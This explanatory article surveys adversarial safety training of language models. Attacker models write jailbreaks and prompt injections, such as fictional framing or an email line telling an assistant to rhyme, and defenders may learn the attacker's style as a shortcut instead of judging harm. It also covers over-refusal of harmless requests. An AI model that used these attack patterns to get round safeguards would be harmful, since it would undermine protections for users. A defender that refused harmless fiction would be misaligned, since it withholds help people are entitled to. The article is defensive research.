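# When Safety Training on Machine-Written Attacks Teaches a Model the Attacker's Style

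## How do language models learn from attacks written by other models?

Adversarial training trains a language model on prompts written to make it misbehave. Another language model, called the attacker, often writes these prompts. The model being trained, called the defender, answers them, and a judge (another model or a simple program) decides whether the defender failed. Training then adjusts the defender to make the same failure less likely. This method produces more hostile prompts than any team of people could write, but the defender may learn to recognise the attacker's writing style rather than whether a request is harmful. If so, it can fail when someone else writes the attack.

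### Refusals, attacks and how to count them

In refusal training, developers give a model requests that it should decline along with requests that it should answer, and adjust it until it does both. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), an OpenAI paper, describes the traditional version as a yes-or-no decision about the prompt, in which a safe prompt gets full help and an unsafe one gets a flat refusal. The response then depends heavily on wording. OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, fully answered a question about igniting a firework material from a distance when it was phrased as a dry engineering exercise, but refused when it was phrased a little more bluntly, although both versions asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to "safe-completions", where training scores the reply instead of the presumed intent of the person asking.

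A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get a model to give help it should refuse. For example, if a tutoring model rightly refuses to write a pupil's essay, the pupil might attempt a jailbreak by asking for the same essay as a speech by a character in a play.

A prompt injection places hostile instructions in material that a model reads while it works, to divert it from its user's task. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise her email, and one of the emails contains a line telling the assistant to write in rhyme. If the summary rhymes, the injection worked. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes jailbreaks as a kind of direct prompting attack and lists indirect prompt injection separately. Others use the terms more loosely. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attacker model that OpenAI built, also uses "direct" prompt injection for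 cases where a user's own message tries to override the system developer's instructions.

Some developers put a guard model beside the main one, a separate classifier that labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. In the tutoring case, it would flag messages that ask for a finished essay. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) names two such classifiers, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, as possible judges for training. A guard model can also be the defender, since it too can learn from hostile prompts.

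The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attacks that make the defender do what it should not. If a hundred emails carry the rhyming instruction and seven summaries rhyme, the rate is 7%. Papers count differently. Wallace and colleagues count a test scenario as broken when at least one of several attempts succeeds, so their rate climbs with the number of attempts. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, reports the share of harmful goals for which a particular classifier judged the defender's reply harmful. Percentages from different papers are therefore rarely comparable without checking how many tries the attacker had and how success was judged.

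A defender that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so researchers also measure false refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The test suite *XSTest* (2023) collects harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as asking how to "kill a Python process" (stop a running program) or "blow up a balloon". The paper takes refusals of these prompts as evidence of lexical overfitting, meaning that the model reacts to a word instead of the request.

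### One round of training

The details vary between laboratories, but a round with both models in training goes roughly as follows, with the rhyming email as the example.

1. The attacker model gets a goal: make the summary rhyme. It may also get a fixed place to put its text, such as the body of one email, and permission to touch nothing else.
2. The attacker writes an attack. Some set-ups allow a single attempt. Bullwinkel and colleagues also train attackers that converse with the defender for up to five turns, and Wallace and colleagues let theirs test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting one.
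3. A check throws out invalid attacks, for instance those that alter something a real outsider could not reach. These earn the attacker nothing.
4. The defender does its job and summarises the inbox, rigged email included.
5. The judge scores the result. A few lines of code can settle some goals. For harmful advice the judge is usually another language model with a written scoring guide; Bullwinkel and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which gives a score between 0 and 1 according to whether the reply fits the goal, how harmful it is and how much detail it contains.
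6. Training updates the defender towards the right behaviour. Against a jailbreak that means refusing, or giving only the safe part of the help. Against an injection it means ignoring the planted line and finishing the summary.
7. Training updates the attacker in the opposite direction, so that it writes more of what succeeded.

Training also has to include harmless requests, or the defender can win by refusing everything. In the Microsoft set-up, each batch for the defender combines adversarial goals, for which it earns one minus the attacker's score, with harmless requests, for which it earns a helpfulness score. Liu and colleagues have the attacker rewrite the harmless requests too. Their seed prompts include a request for a program that deletes government files and a harmless counterpart that asks for a program that reads public government files. The attacker rewrites both, and it wins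 if the defender helps with the harmful one or refuses the harmless one.

This difference in design matters because harmful requests in the Microsoft objective reach the defender in the attacker's prose, while harmless ones come straight from an existing dataset. The defender could therefore learn to separate the two groups by writing style alone. This may help explain why compliance with harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, fell from 99.2% to 95.6% after training against a smaller attacker and to 88.8% after training against a larger one. But a stronger attacker might instead have made the defender more cautious in general.

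### Labelled examples and rewards

The defender can be trained in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning pairs each hostile prompt with the reply the model should give, and makes that reply more probable. In reinforcement learning, the defender writes several replies of its own, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

OpenAI's safe-completion training uses the two in sequence. Yuan and colleagues first attach the relevant safety policy to each prompt, let a reasoning model answer with the policy in view, and discard unsafe answers. They then remove the policy from the prompt and use the remaining answers as labelled examples. In the reward stage a reply earns

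$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $s$ is a safety score and $h$ a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe reply has $s = 0$ and earns nothing however helpful it is, while a curt refusal is safe and earns little.

In either form, the signal applies to a whole prompt and a whole reply. It doesn't mark which feature of the prompt made the request harmful, so the defender has to infer that from what the refused prompts have in common.

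### Fixed attacks, frozen attackers and co-training

The features that refused prompts share depend on where the prompts come from. The simplest source is a fixed set of attacks that people or models wrote once and that the defender then uses for training. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this the typical arrangement, and note that models trained this way can resist the attacks in the set but still fail against an attacker who changes strategy.

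A frozen attacker is a model that keeps writing new prompts throughout the defender's training but whose own weights stay fixed. If it can query the defender, it can adapt within a single attempt, but its general attack patterns stay the same.

Co-training updates both the attacker and the defender. The Microsoft researchers alternate between training the attacker for ten steps and the defender for ten steps, keeping the other model fixed each time. They also train the attacker alone beforehand. When both models started untrained, the defender quickly dominated, which the researchers think happened because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones.

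Researchers disagree about whether one model should play both attacker and defender. Liu and colleagues use a single model that attacks and defends in turn, partly to save computation. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains two separate models instead, arguing that shared parameters mix up opposed aims. For example, the attacker may start refusing to write attacks because the same network is learning to refuse. The worry is plausible for any two roles with such different standards for a good answer, although Liu and colleagues report stable training once they normalise the rewards for each role separately.

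### What the defender should minimise, and what it does minimise

The mathematics predates language models. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, worked on image classifiers, which tiny changes to a picture can fool. They wrote the goal of training as

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

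Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, $x$ for a picture drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ for its correct label, and $L$ for the loss, a number that is large when the classifier is wrong. The attacker picks the change $\delta$ in the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$ that makes the loss largest. The defender picks the parameters that make this worst-case loss as small as possible. If that loss is close to zero, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ fools the classifier, but this guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$.

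For pictures, $\mathcal{S}$ can be the set of changes too small to notice. For a language model that anyone can type to, it is closer to the set of all prompts. Liu and colleagues accordingly let the attacker write the whole prompt. With $\pi_A$ for the attacker, $\pi_D$ for the defender, $a$ for the attacker's prompt, $d$ for the defender's reply and $r$ for a judge's score that is high when the reply is good, their game is

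$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_A,\, d \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid a)} \big[ r(a, d) \big].$$

They prove that at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender's reply to every prompt is safe. The defender could always refuse, which by assumption scores zero, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. The attacker cannot push the score below that average by switching prompts, so no prompt yields a score below zero, as an unsafe reply would.

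The step that carries the weight is "any other prompt". It assumes an attacker that could switch to whatever wording would work best. A real attacker model writes what its own training has made probable, and Liu and colleagues grant that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. Leaving aside the harmless requests, what the defender minimises in a given stretch of training is nearer to

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, a_i), \qquad a_i \sim \pi_A,$$

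an average over $n$ prompts that one particular attacker happened to write. The maximum over all prompts has become a sample of one writer's habits.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in methods that start from a fixed list of harmful prompts and search for the worst small disturbance around each. The first is failing to find the worst disturbance near a given training prompt, which the paper argues existing methods handle well. The second is that the training prompts cover too little of what people might write, which it argues existing methods neglect. This would explain why, as earlier researchers found, a model can refuse an elaborate, computer-optimised attack and then comply when somebody translates the same request into a less common language or puts it in the past tense. Those rewordings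 are ordinary sentences that were missing from the training prompts.

### Why laboratories let models write the attacks

The practice goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). Until then, testers had written hostile prompts by hand, which is slow and expensive and so limits the number and variety of failures they find. Perez and colleagues used a language model to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, then used a classifier to identify the offensive replies. From a one-line instruction, the model produced half a million questions, of which 3.7%, or 18,444, drew offensive replies. The human-written set they used for comparison had 2,598 opening questions. They then trained the attacker with rewards, and its best version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but its questions were less varied.

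Perez and colleagues used the attacker to find failures. A further step is to train the defender on those failures, mainly so that the attacks can adapt to it. Wallace and colleagues argue that collections of attacks from human testers, prompted models and real use are too small, so a defender soon overfits to their patterns, whereas an attacker that is also being trained can adapt as the defender changes. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) notes that methods for training models to resist attacks continued to improve in 2025, with success rates for prompt injection falling over time.

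Perez and colleagues also recognised early on that an attacker model inherits the biases of the text it learned from and favours some topics over others. Their remedy was to generate hundreds of thousands of questions, so that the rarer kinds should appear too. This works for questions the attacker seldom writes but helps much less with those it almost never writes, and a defender can learn a bad rule from that gap in the attacks.

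Suppose an attacker model finds, early in training, that a forbidden request gets through when it is placed inside a story about two robots. The judge marks these stories as successes, so the attacker writes more of them, and soon every attack in the training data is a story about two robots. The harmless prompts ask about recipes, homework and travel. The defender is trained to refuse the stories and answer the rest. It could learn to work out what each request is for, or it could learn to refuse whenever two robots appear. The robot rule makes no mistakes on this data, so training doesn't penalize it. A defender that learns this rule will refuse a parent who asks for a bedtime story about two robots who lose a kite, and will answer the original forbidden request when it is placed inside a letter between two sailors.

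## What is an artifact, and what would show that a defender relies on one?

The two robots are an artifact, a feature of the training attacks that comes from how they were produced and not from their harmfulness. "Refuse whenever two robots appear" is a shortcut, a rule that uses an artifact to work on the training data and fails where the artifact no longer goes with harm. Reading the training prompts can reveal artifacts, but only a defender's behaviour on other prompts can show whether it relies on them.

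*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects failures of this kind from across machine learning. In one, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network easily sorted new pictures with the shapes in the same corners, but did no better than chance when the shapes moved. It had learned position, and the training pictures gave no evidence that shape was what mattered.

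The usual check on a trained model doesn't detect this. Developers set aside a random part of their data, train on the rest, and test on the held-back part. A model that has only memorised its training examples will do badly, but a model with a shortcut will do well because the held-back examples contain the same artifact. A defender that refuses 99% of fresh attacks from its own training attacker could therefore have learned either rule about the robots.

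### When a surface feature beats intent

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, give a condition for when to expect a shortcut. Let $x$ be a prompt, $z$ its label (benign or attack), and $\phi(x)$ some surface feature, such as a particular word or the prompt's topic. Training can succeed by relying on $\phi$ when

$$I(\phi(x); z) \gg I(\text{intent}(x); z).$$

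$I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If half the prompts are attacks, a feature that always determines the label has one bit of mutual information with it, and an unrelated feature has none.

Read literally, the inequality can't hold on correctly labelled data, because intent then determines the label completely and no surface feature can carry more information about it. The condition makes sense only if "intent" means the model's current estimate of intent, which is often poor. Working out what a request is for takes some understanding of the world, while recognizing machine-written text takes almost none.

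It also doesn't need the "much greater than" sign, since a small advantage or a tie can be enough. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the usual training methods favour simple functions, and that the usual loss for classifiers puts little pressure on a network to keep learning once it has found one simple predictor. In the robot example, both rules fit the training data perfectly, but the robot rule is much easier to learn.

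### A worked example

Suppose an attacker model writes 1,000 attacks, and 950 of them wrap the request in fiction. Of 1,000 harmless prompts, 20 use fiction. The rule "refuse fiction" handles 950 attacks and 980 harmless prompts correctly, or 96.5% of the total. Suppose the defender can also judge intent with 94% accuracy on both attacks and harmless prompts. The fiction rule is more accurate, and the fictional frame also gives more information about whether a prompt is an attack, about 0.79 bits compared with 0.67 for the intent judgement.

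Here, a defender that weighs both signals optimally makes the same decisions as one that uses only the fictional frame, assuming that the intent judgement errs equally often with and without fiction. The signals disagree in two cases. Among fictional prompts judged innocent, about 57 are attacks and 19 are harmless, so the best decision is to refuse. Among non-fictional prompts judged harmful, about 47 are attacks and 59 are harmless, so the best decision is to answer.

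After deployment, the defender may also face attacks written by people. If 30% of those use fiction, the rule misses the other 70%. If 40% of the harmless requests on the service involve fiction, the defender refuses that 40%. Testing on a held-out sample of the training data would not have revealed these failures, because the rule scores 96.5% there too.

Adding 1,000 harmless prompts, 950 of which use fiction, to the training data lowers the fiction rule's accuracy to 66%. The rule correctly classifies 950 attacks, 980 of the original harmless prompts and only 50 of the new ones, or 1,980 out of 3,000. The intent judgement stays at 94%, so training no longer favours the fiction rule.

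The defender can still do slightly better than judging intent alone, at about 94.5%, by refusing only prompts that are fictional and look harmful. This rule allows nearly all the harmless fiction but still misses every attack that isn't fiction, because the defender learned nothing about those from the new prompts. On the human attacks above it would catch about 28%, slightly fewer than the crude rule did. Only experiments can show whether real defenders learn such a rule, but the possibility is a reason to check missed attacks and false refusals separately.

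### Precedents in language inference

Researchers have studied this problem longest in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For SNLI, a widely used data set, paid workers read a caption (the premise) and wrote three sentences (the hypotheses), one for each answer.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task makes no sense without the premise, yet the classifier was right 67% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. It could do this because the workers who wrote the hypotheses had fallen into habits. To contradict a caption, they often wrote "nobody" or "no", or said that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write something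 that followed from the caption, they made it vaguer, for example by changing a dog to an animal. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which included an example with the words "animals" and "outdoors".

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test questions into those that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. This gap is large, but artifacts may not explain all of it, because the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

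They also observe that artifacts don't make any single example wrong. A contradiction containing "nobody" is still a contradiction, just as a forbidden request inside a robot story is still an attack. The problem is how often a feature appears with each label, which makes deleting examples an awkward fix. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a new artifact that points to the other two classes. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the artifacts across the labels instead, and the 1,000 extra prompts in the worked example are an attempt at that. SNLI still has its artifacts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top clues to contradiction.

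Hypotheses written by language models also contain clues to their labels. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the same instructions as the human workers. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses correctly labeled 86% to 96% of the machine-written examples and 72% of the human-written ones. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions.

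Some of these clues were specific to one writer. The classifier trained on GPT-4's sentences scored 96% on GPT-4's own, but 73% on Llama 2's, 68% on Mistral's and 65% on human ones. Other clues were shared between writers. A classifier trained on human sentences scored 88% on GPT-4's but only 72% on human ones, so GPT-4 seems to have some of the same habits as the workers and to follow them more consistently. This is probably the closest parallel to machine-written attacks outside safety research, although a language model that follows instructions once differs from an attacker trained towards whatever works.

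An artifact in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. To test whether models relied on a suspected shortcut, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, wrote questions on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The shortcut was to assume that a sentence follows from another if all its words appear there. By this rule, "the doctor was paid by the actor" implies "the doctor paid the actor". All four models they tested did well on the ordinary test. They were nearly perfect on questions where the shortcut gave the right answer, but where it gave the wrong one, most scores were under 10%. Guessing would score 50%.

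The training data contained only 261 counterexamples to the shortcut, against 2,158 cases that supported it. In 133 of the counterexamples, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, so a model could have handled them with a second shortcut ("negation means contradiction") and kept the first. Similarly, a few fictional prompts among the harmless training examples may not be enough to stop a defender from learning a rule like "refuse fiction".

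Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds. The background was the artifact, and pairing each type of bird with each background gave four groups. Waterbirds mostly appeared on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed one on land. The network's accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in its worst group. It had classified every training picture correctly, so it had presumably memorised the exceptions while relying on the background for new pictures. Average accuracy hides the same kind of failure in the worked example, where the fiction rule is right 96.5% of the time overall but never on a harmless story.

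### Precedents in image attacks

Training on attacks can itself create a shortcut, which researchers first saw in image classifiers. The simplest attack on a classifier uses the picture's correct label to find the direction that most increases the classifier's error, then nudges every pixel slightly in that direction in a single step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a classifier on pictures altered this way and found that it became much more accurate on attacked pictures than on untouched ones. This gap would be surprising if the classifier had only learned to withstand the attack.

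They called the effect label leaking. The attack used the correct label to alter the picture, and the alteration was so simple and predictable that the classifier could learn to recognise it, which revealed the label. They say a label has leaked when the classifier gets a picture right if the attack used the true label and wrong if it did not. The effect disappeared with attacks that didn't use the label. It also disappeared with attacks that took many small steps, presumably because their output is more varied. The counterpart for language models is an attacker whose phrasing is so regular that it marks a prompt as an attack.

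Kurakin and colleagues also show how hard it is to tell whether a defender fails because an attack is different or because it is stronger. Training on a one-step attack that didn't use the true label raised accuracy under that attack from 27.2% to 74.5% at medium strength. Under a many-step attack of the same size, the trained classifier scored 3.0%. But an untrained classifier scored only 1.8%, so the many-step attack was much stronger to begin with, and the low score doesn't prove that the trained classifier relied on a shortcut. Similarly, when a defender resists its training attacker but fails against a skilled human, the human may just be a stronger attacker.

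Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found a related failure with a different cause. The one-step attack assumes that the classifier's error changes smoothly around a picture. Training had made the error surface jagged close to each picture, so the attack computed poor directions. Training had weakened the attack more than it had strengthened the classifier. Attacks computed on the trained classifier were weaker even against other, undefended models. The classifier misclassified 26.6% of pictures under the attack computed on itself, and 40.8% under the worst attack computed on another model.

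Tramèr and colleagues' remedy was to mix in attacks made on several other models whose weights stayed fixed. With two such models, the error rate under the worst outside attack fell from 40.8% to 34.0%, while the error rate on untouched pictures rose from 22.0% to 23.6%. Adding a third model lowered the error rate under attack only to 33.4%. They therefore credit most of the gain to separating the attack from the model being trained, and only a little to the variety of fixed models. For co-training, their result suggests that a fall in the training attacker's success rate may reflect a weaker attacker rather than a better defender.

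### What else could explain the same failures

A defender may miss a human-written jailbreak because it memorised particular training prompts, not because it uses a shortcut. If so, it will also miss new attacks from the attacker it was trained against, and testing it on a held-back sample of those attacks will reveal this.

Or it may never have met that kind of attack. A defender that has seen only English jailbreaks may comply with one in Welsh simply because nothing in training connected Welsh requests with harm. This is the gap in coverage that Hu and colleagues describe. It involves no rule that misfires, so it gives no reason to expect false refusals of harmless English. Leaving a whole data set out of training and testing on it afterwards mixes the two problems together. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, separates them to some extent, for classifiers that detect malicious prompts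 from a language model's internal activations. For each feature $j$ that the classifier uses, Fomin compares its weight $w_j$ in the full classifier with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ after retraining without data set $i$, and takes the worst case:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A value near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever data set is left out. A value near zero or below means its importance came from one particular data set, and Fomin counts such features as shortcuts. But this test requires access to the weights and many rounds of retraining, which is easy for a small classifier but takes a lot of computation for a whole language model.

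Relying on an artifact is hardest to distinguish from using style as fair evidence, because some ways of writing do correlate with bad intent. In prompt injection, the form is part of the attack, since a line in an email that gives orders to the reader's AI assistant is suspicious whatever it asks for. A style is an artifact when its link with harm comes from how the training attacks were produced and doesn't hold in use. In the worked example, a fictional frame appears in 95% of the training attacks and 2% of the original harmless prompts. In use, it appears in 30% of attacks and 40% of the harmless requests to the fiction-heavy service, so there it is weak evidence that a request is harmless.

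Even when a style really is more common in attacks, that seldom justifies refusing on style alone. Suppose fiction were still 47.5 times as common among attacks as among harmless requests once the model was in use, and one prompt in 1,000 were harmful. A million prompts would then include 950 fictional attacks and 19,980 harmless requests for fiction, so if the model refused them all, only about 4.5% of those refusals would be correct. Training sets that are half attacks hide this problem because they make harmful prompts look about as common as harmless ones.

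### The four-cell test

We can mostly distinguish these possibilities by varying harm and style separately and checking which one refusals follow. This takes four kinds of prompt: harmful and harmless requests, each written in the training attacker's style and in another style.

The prompts should come in matched sets. A tester picks harmful and harmless requests that training didn't use, and has the attacker used in training write each one in its usual style. People, or an unrelated model, write the same requests in their own way. Raters who don't know who wrote each prompt confirm that the rewriting didn't change whether the request is harmful. To check that the styles differ, the tester can train a small classifier to tell them apart, a method Geirhos and colleagues recommend for detecting differences between datasets. The tester then measures refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests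 in each style, before and after the defender's training.

The table gives invented refusal rates for one model before training and for four defenders that training might produce from it. The bottom two rows summarise these rates as an effect of style and an effect of harm, in percentage points. The effect of style is how much more often the defender refuses prompts in the attacker's style than prompts in the other style, averaged over harmful and harmless requests. The effect of harm is how much more often it refuses harmful requests than harmless ones, averaged over the two styles.

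| | Before training | Judges intent | Judges style | Needs both | More cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, attacker's style | 30% | 92% | 95% | 92% | 70% |
| Harmful, other style | 35% | 88% | 38% | 38% | 72% |
| Harmless, attacker's style | 4% | 6% | 80% | 8% | 40% |
| Harmless, other style | 2% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 38% |
| Effect of style | −1.5 | 3.5 | 67.5 | 30 | 0 |
| Effect of harm | 29.5 | 85.5 | 25.5 | 60 | 32 |

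The usual report would include only the first and fourth rows, which cover harmful prompts from the training attacker and ordinary harmless prompts. On those rows, the defender that judges style looks slightly better than the one that judges intent. But on the two middle rows, the defender that judges style refuses 80% of the harmless prompts that look like attacks and misses 62% of the attacks that don't.

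The defender at the end of the worked example needs both signals before it refuses. It refuses almost no harmless prompts, so it would pass a test for false refusals. Its reliance on the artifact shows up only on harmful prompts in another style.

Memorising can't produce the pattern in the style column, because every prompt is new to the defender, and a defender that had only memorised its training attacks would refuse few new ones in any style. General caution would raise refusals of harmless requests in both styles, as in the last column. If the model was already oversensitive to certain words before training, the first column shows it. XSTest found this problem in existing models, and without a measurement from before training, a tester could easily wrongly attribute it to the attacker. The matched requests keep topic constant, and the rates before training show whether one style was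 already the stronger attack.

The test can't distinguish a defender that needs both signals from one that never learned to recognise harm outside the attacker's style, because both produce the same four rates. This hardly matters to anyone who deploys the defender, since both miss the same attacks. The test also covers only the ways in which the two styles differ. If the training attacker and the human writers share a habit, a defender could depend on that habit and still pass. The classifier that was trained on human sentences did so well on GPT-4's that such shared habits seem to exist. Testing with several other styles would help. The four rates also can't show whether the reliance on style is unfair, because that depends on how often the style goes with harm among the people who will use the model.

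No published study appears to have run all of this on a defender trained against an attacker that was itself learning. Li and colleagues come closest in method. They keep a prompt harmless, change one surface feature at a time, and compare models before and after defence training. When they insert a word common in attacks, they also plan a control prompt with an unrelated technical term of similar length, so that a rise in refusals can't be attributed merely to an odd word. But these experiments test only harmless prompts, and the defence training used fixed collections of attacks.

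*Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025) tests defences on harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, mixed with harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The defence it proposes wrongly flagged 2.18% of these prompts. Another defence, Intention Analysis, which first has a model spell out what the user wants, wrongly flagged 34.89%, probably because the jailbreak wording led it to misjudge the user's intent. So a method designed to judge intent can still react to form. The paper compares defences, though, and doesn't follow one model through training against an attacker.

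The co-training studies have the opposite gap. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained against a learning attacker and found that compliance fell on harmless prompts, but those prompts were not in the attacker's style. Liu and colleagues have an attacker that rewrites both harmful and harmless requests. They would only need to add the same requests in someone else's words and measure refusal rates before and after training.

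## Do machine-written attacks have recognisable patterns?

A defender can learn a shortcut only if its training attacks contain an artifact. The artifact could come from the reward used to train the attacker, the attacker's usual writing style, or the list of harmful requests that developers give it. Researchers have most closely studied attackers rewarded only for success.

### How a reward for success can narrow an attacker

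Attacker narrowing, also called mode collapse, is the tendency of a trained attacker to repeat a few kinds of attack. Suppose an attacker writes 10% of its attacks as stories about two robots and the rest in other styles. The robot stories succeed 30% of the time and the others 20%. If training makes the attacker write each kind in proportion to its share of the last round's successes, robot stories make up 46% of the attacks after five rounds, 86% after ten and 98% after fifteen. By then the attacker has almost stopped writing the other kinds, although they still succeed 20% of the time.

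Bullwinkel and colleagues train their attacker with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has a similar tendency. The attacker writes a group of attacks for one goal, and each attack $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, in the simplest version 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Attacks with a positive $A_i$ become more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. In a group of 16 with two successes, each success gets +2.6 and each failure −0.4. With 14 successes, each success gets +0.4 and each failure −2.6. So the attacker learns mostly from its rare successes at the start and from its rare failures later on.

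A style therefore becomes more common only if it succeeds more often than the rest of its group. If 60% of a group succeeds, a style that works half the time averages a score of about −0.2 and becomes less common. The formula has no term for novelty, so a success in a new style scores the same as another robot story.

### Measuring the narrowing

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how far this goes when the attacker and defender are trained together. The attacker was Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B, and the defender was Microsoft's small model Phi-4-mini. The goals came from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. Each of the 12 rounds updated the attacker twice and the defender once. For each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 goals and was rewarded only for success. Its instructions didn't suggest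 any strategies. The defender was trained to prefer a short refusal over the harmful answer it had given, and to keep answering ordinary harmless prompts.

After each attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 goals that training had not used. Tava turned every attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average distance between pairs of attacks on goal $b$ after $u$ attacker updates. Tava's measure, attack diversity retention, compares this spread with that of the untrained attacker:

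$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

A value of 1 means that the attacker has kept all its original variety, and 0.75 means that it has lost a quarter.

Tava ran the experiment three times. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the values were 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, and no 95% interval extended above 0.70. Over the same period, the share of goals on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded rose from 4%, 0% and 0% to 85%, 58% and 77%. Tava scored these attempts against the original defender, so the rise shows that the attacker improved.

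In two of the runs, variety rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value within two updates before it declined. No run met Tava's criterion for narrowing at the checks after rounds 4 and 8. A developer who stopped co-training early could therefore miss the problem.

Some of the decline comes from length. The attacks grew longer in every run, to about twice their original length in two of them, and longer attacks on the same goal tend to have closer embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final values were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, a decline of roughly 30% instead of 38%. However, Tava added this comparison after seeing the data, and it only partly controls for length.

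The kinds of attack changed too. Of the untrained attacker's 20 successes, 13 asked for the forbidden content in another format, such as a list or a piece of code, and none used a hypothetical or fictional frame. In the last three training batches of each run, 63% of the 5,616 successes used such a frame. The third run was an exception in that it ended with four kinds of attack that each made up at least 17% of successes, yet its measured variety fell as far as in the other two runs. Attacks can evidently converge without all using one strategy. However, the strategy labels came from the same embedding model as the distances, and no person checked them.

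The evidence has other gaps. The 26 test goals all come from one list, and only 25 were usable for the comparison. Tava stopped, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that variety had fallen clearly below 0.75 in all three runs, which makes the final intervals look more certain than they are. The experiment also barely measured what the defender learned. The defender's refusals of 56 ordinary harmless prompts rose by at most two, but Tava didn't test it on other people's attacks or on harmless prompts in the attacker's style.

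### Which part of the loop causes it

The defender may be one cause. As it learns to refuse most attacks, fewer kinds still work, and the attacker may concentrate on those. To test this, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, repeated the experiment with a defender that kept learning, with a frozen defender, and with a learning defender but the attacker's learning rate halved, which made each attacker update smaller.

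| | Learning defender | Frozen defender | Learning defender, smaller attacker updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety kept after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Variety kept after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| First update with variety below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker facing a frozen defender narrowed first, which suggests that the defender's learning did not cause the narrowing. A learning defender seems to have delayed the narrowing by about six updates without preventing it, and smaller attacker updates delayed it further.

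The size of the delay is uncertain, because Tava ran each condition once. The runs with a learning and a frozen defender had identical settings for the first two updates, yet their variety differed by 0.16 at the second update. Tava's three earlier runs kept only 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 updates, so the 0.89 in the table looks high for a learning defender. The frozen run's 0.50 is still well below all four of these values.

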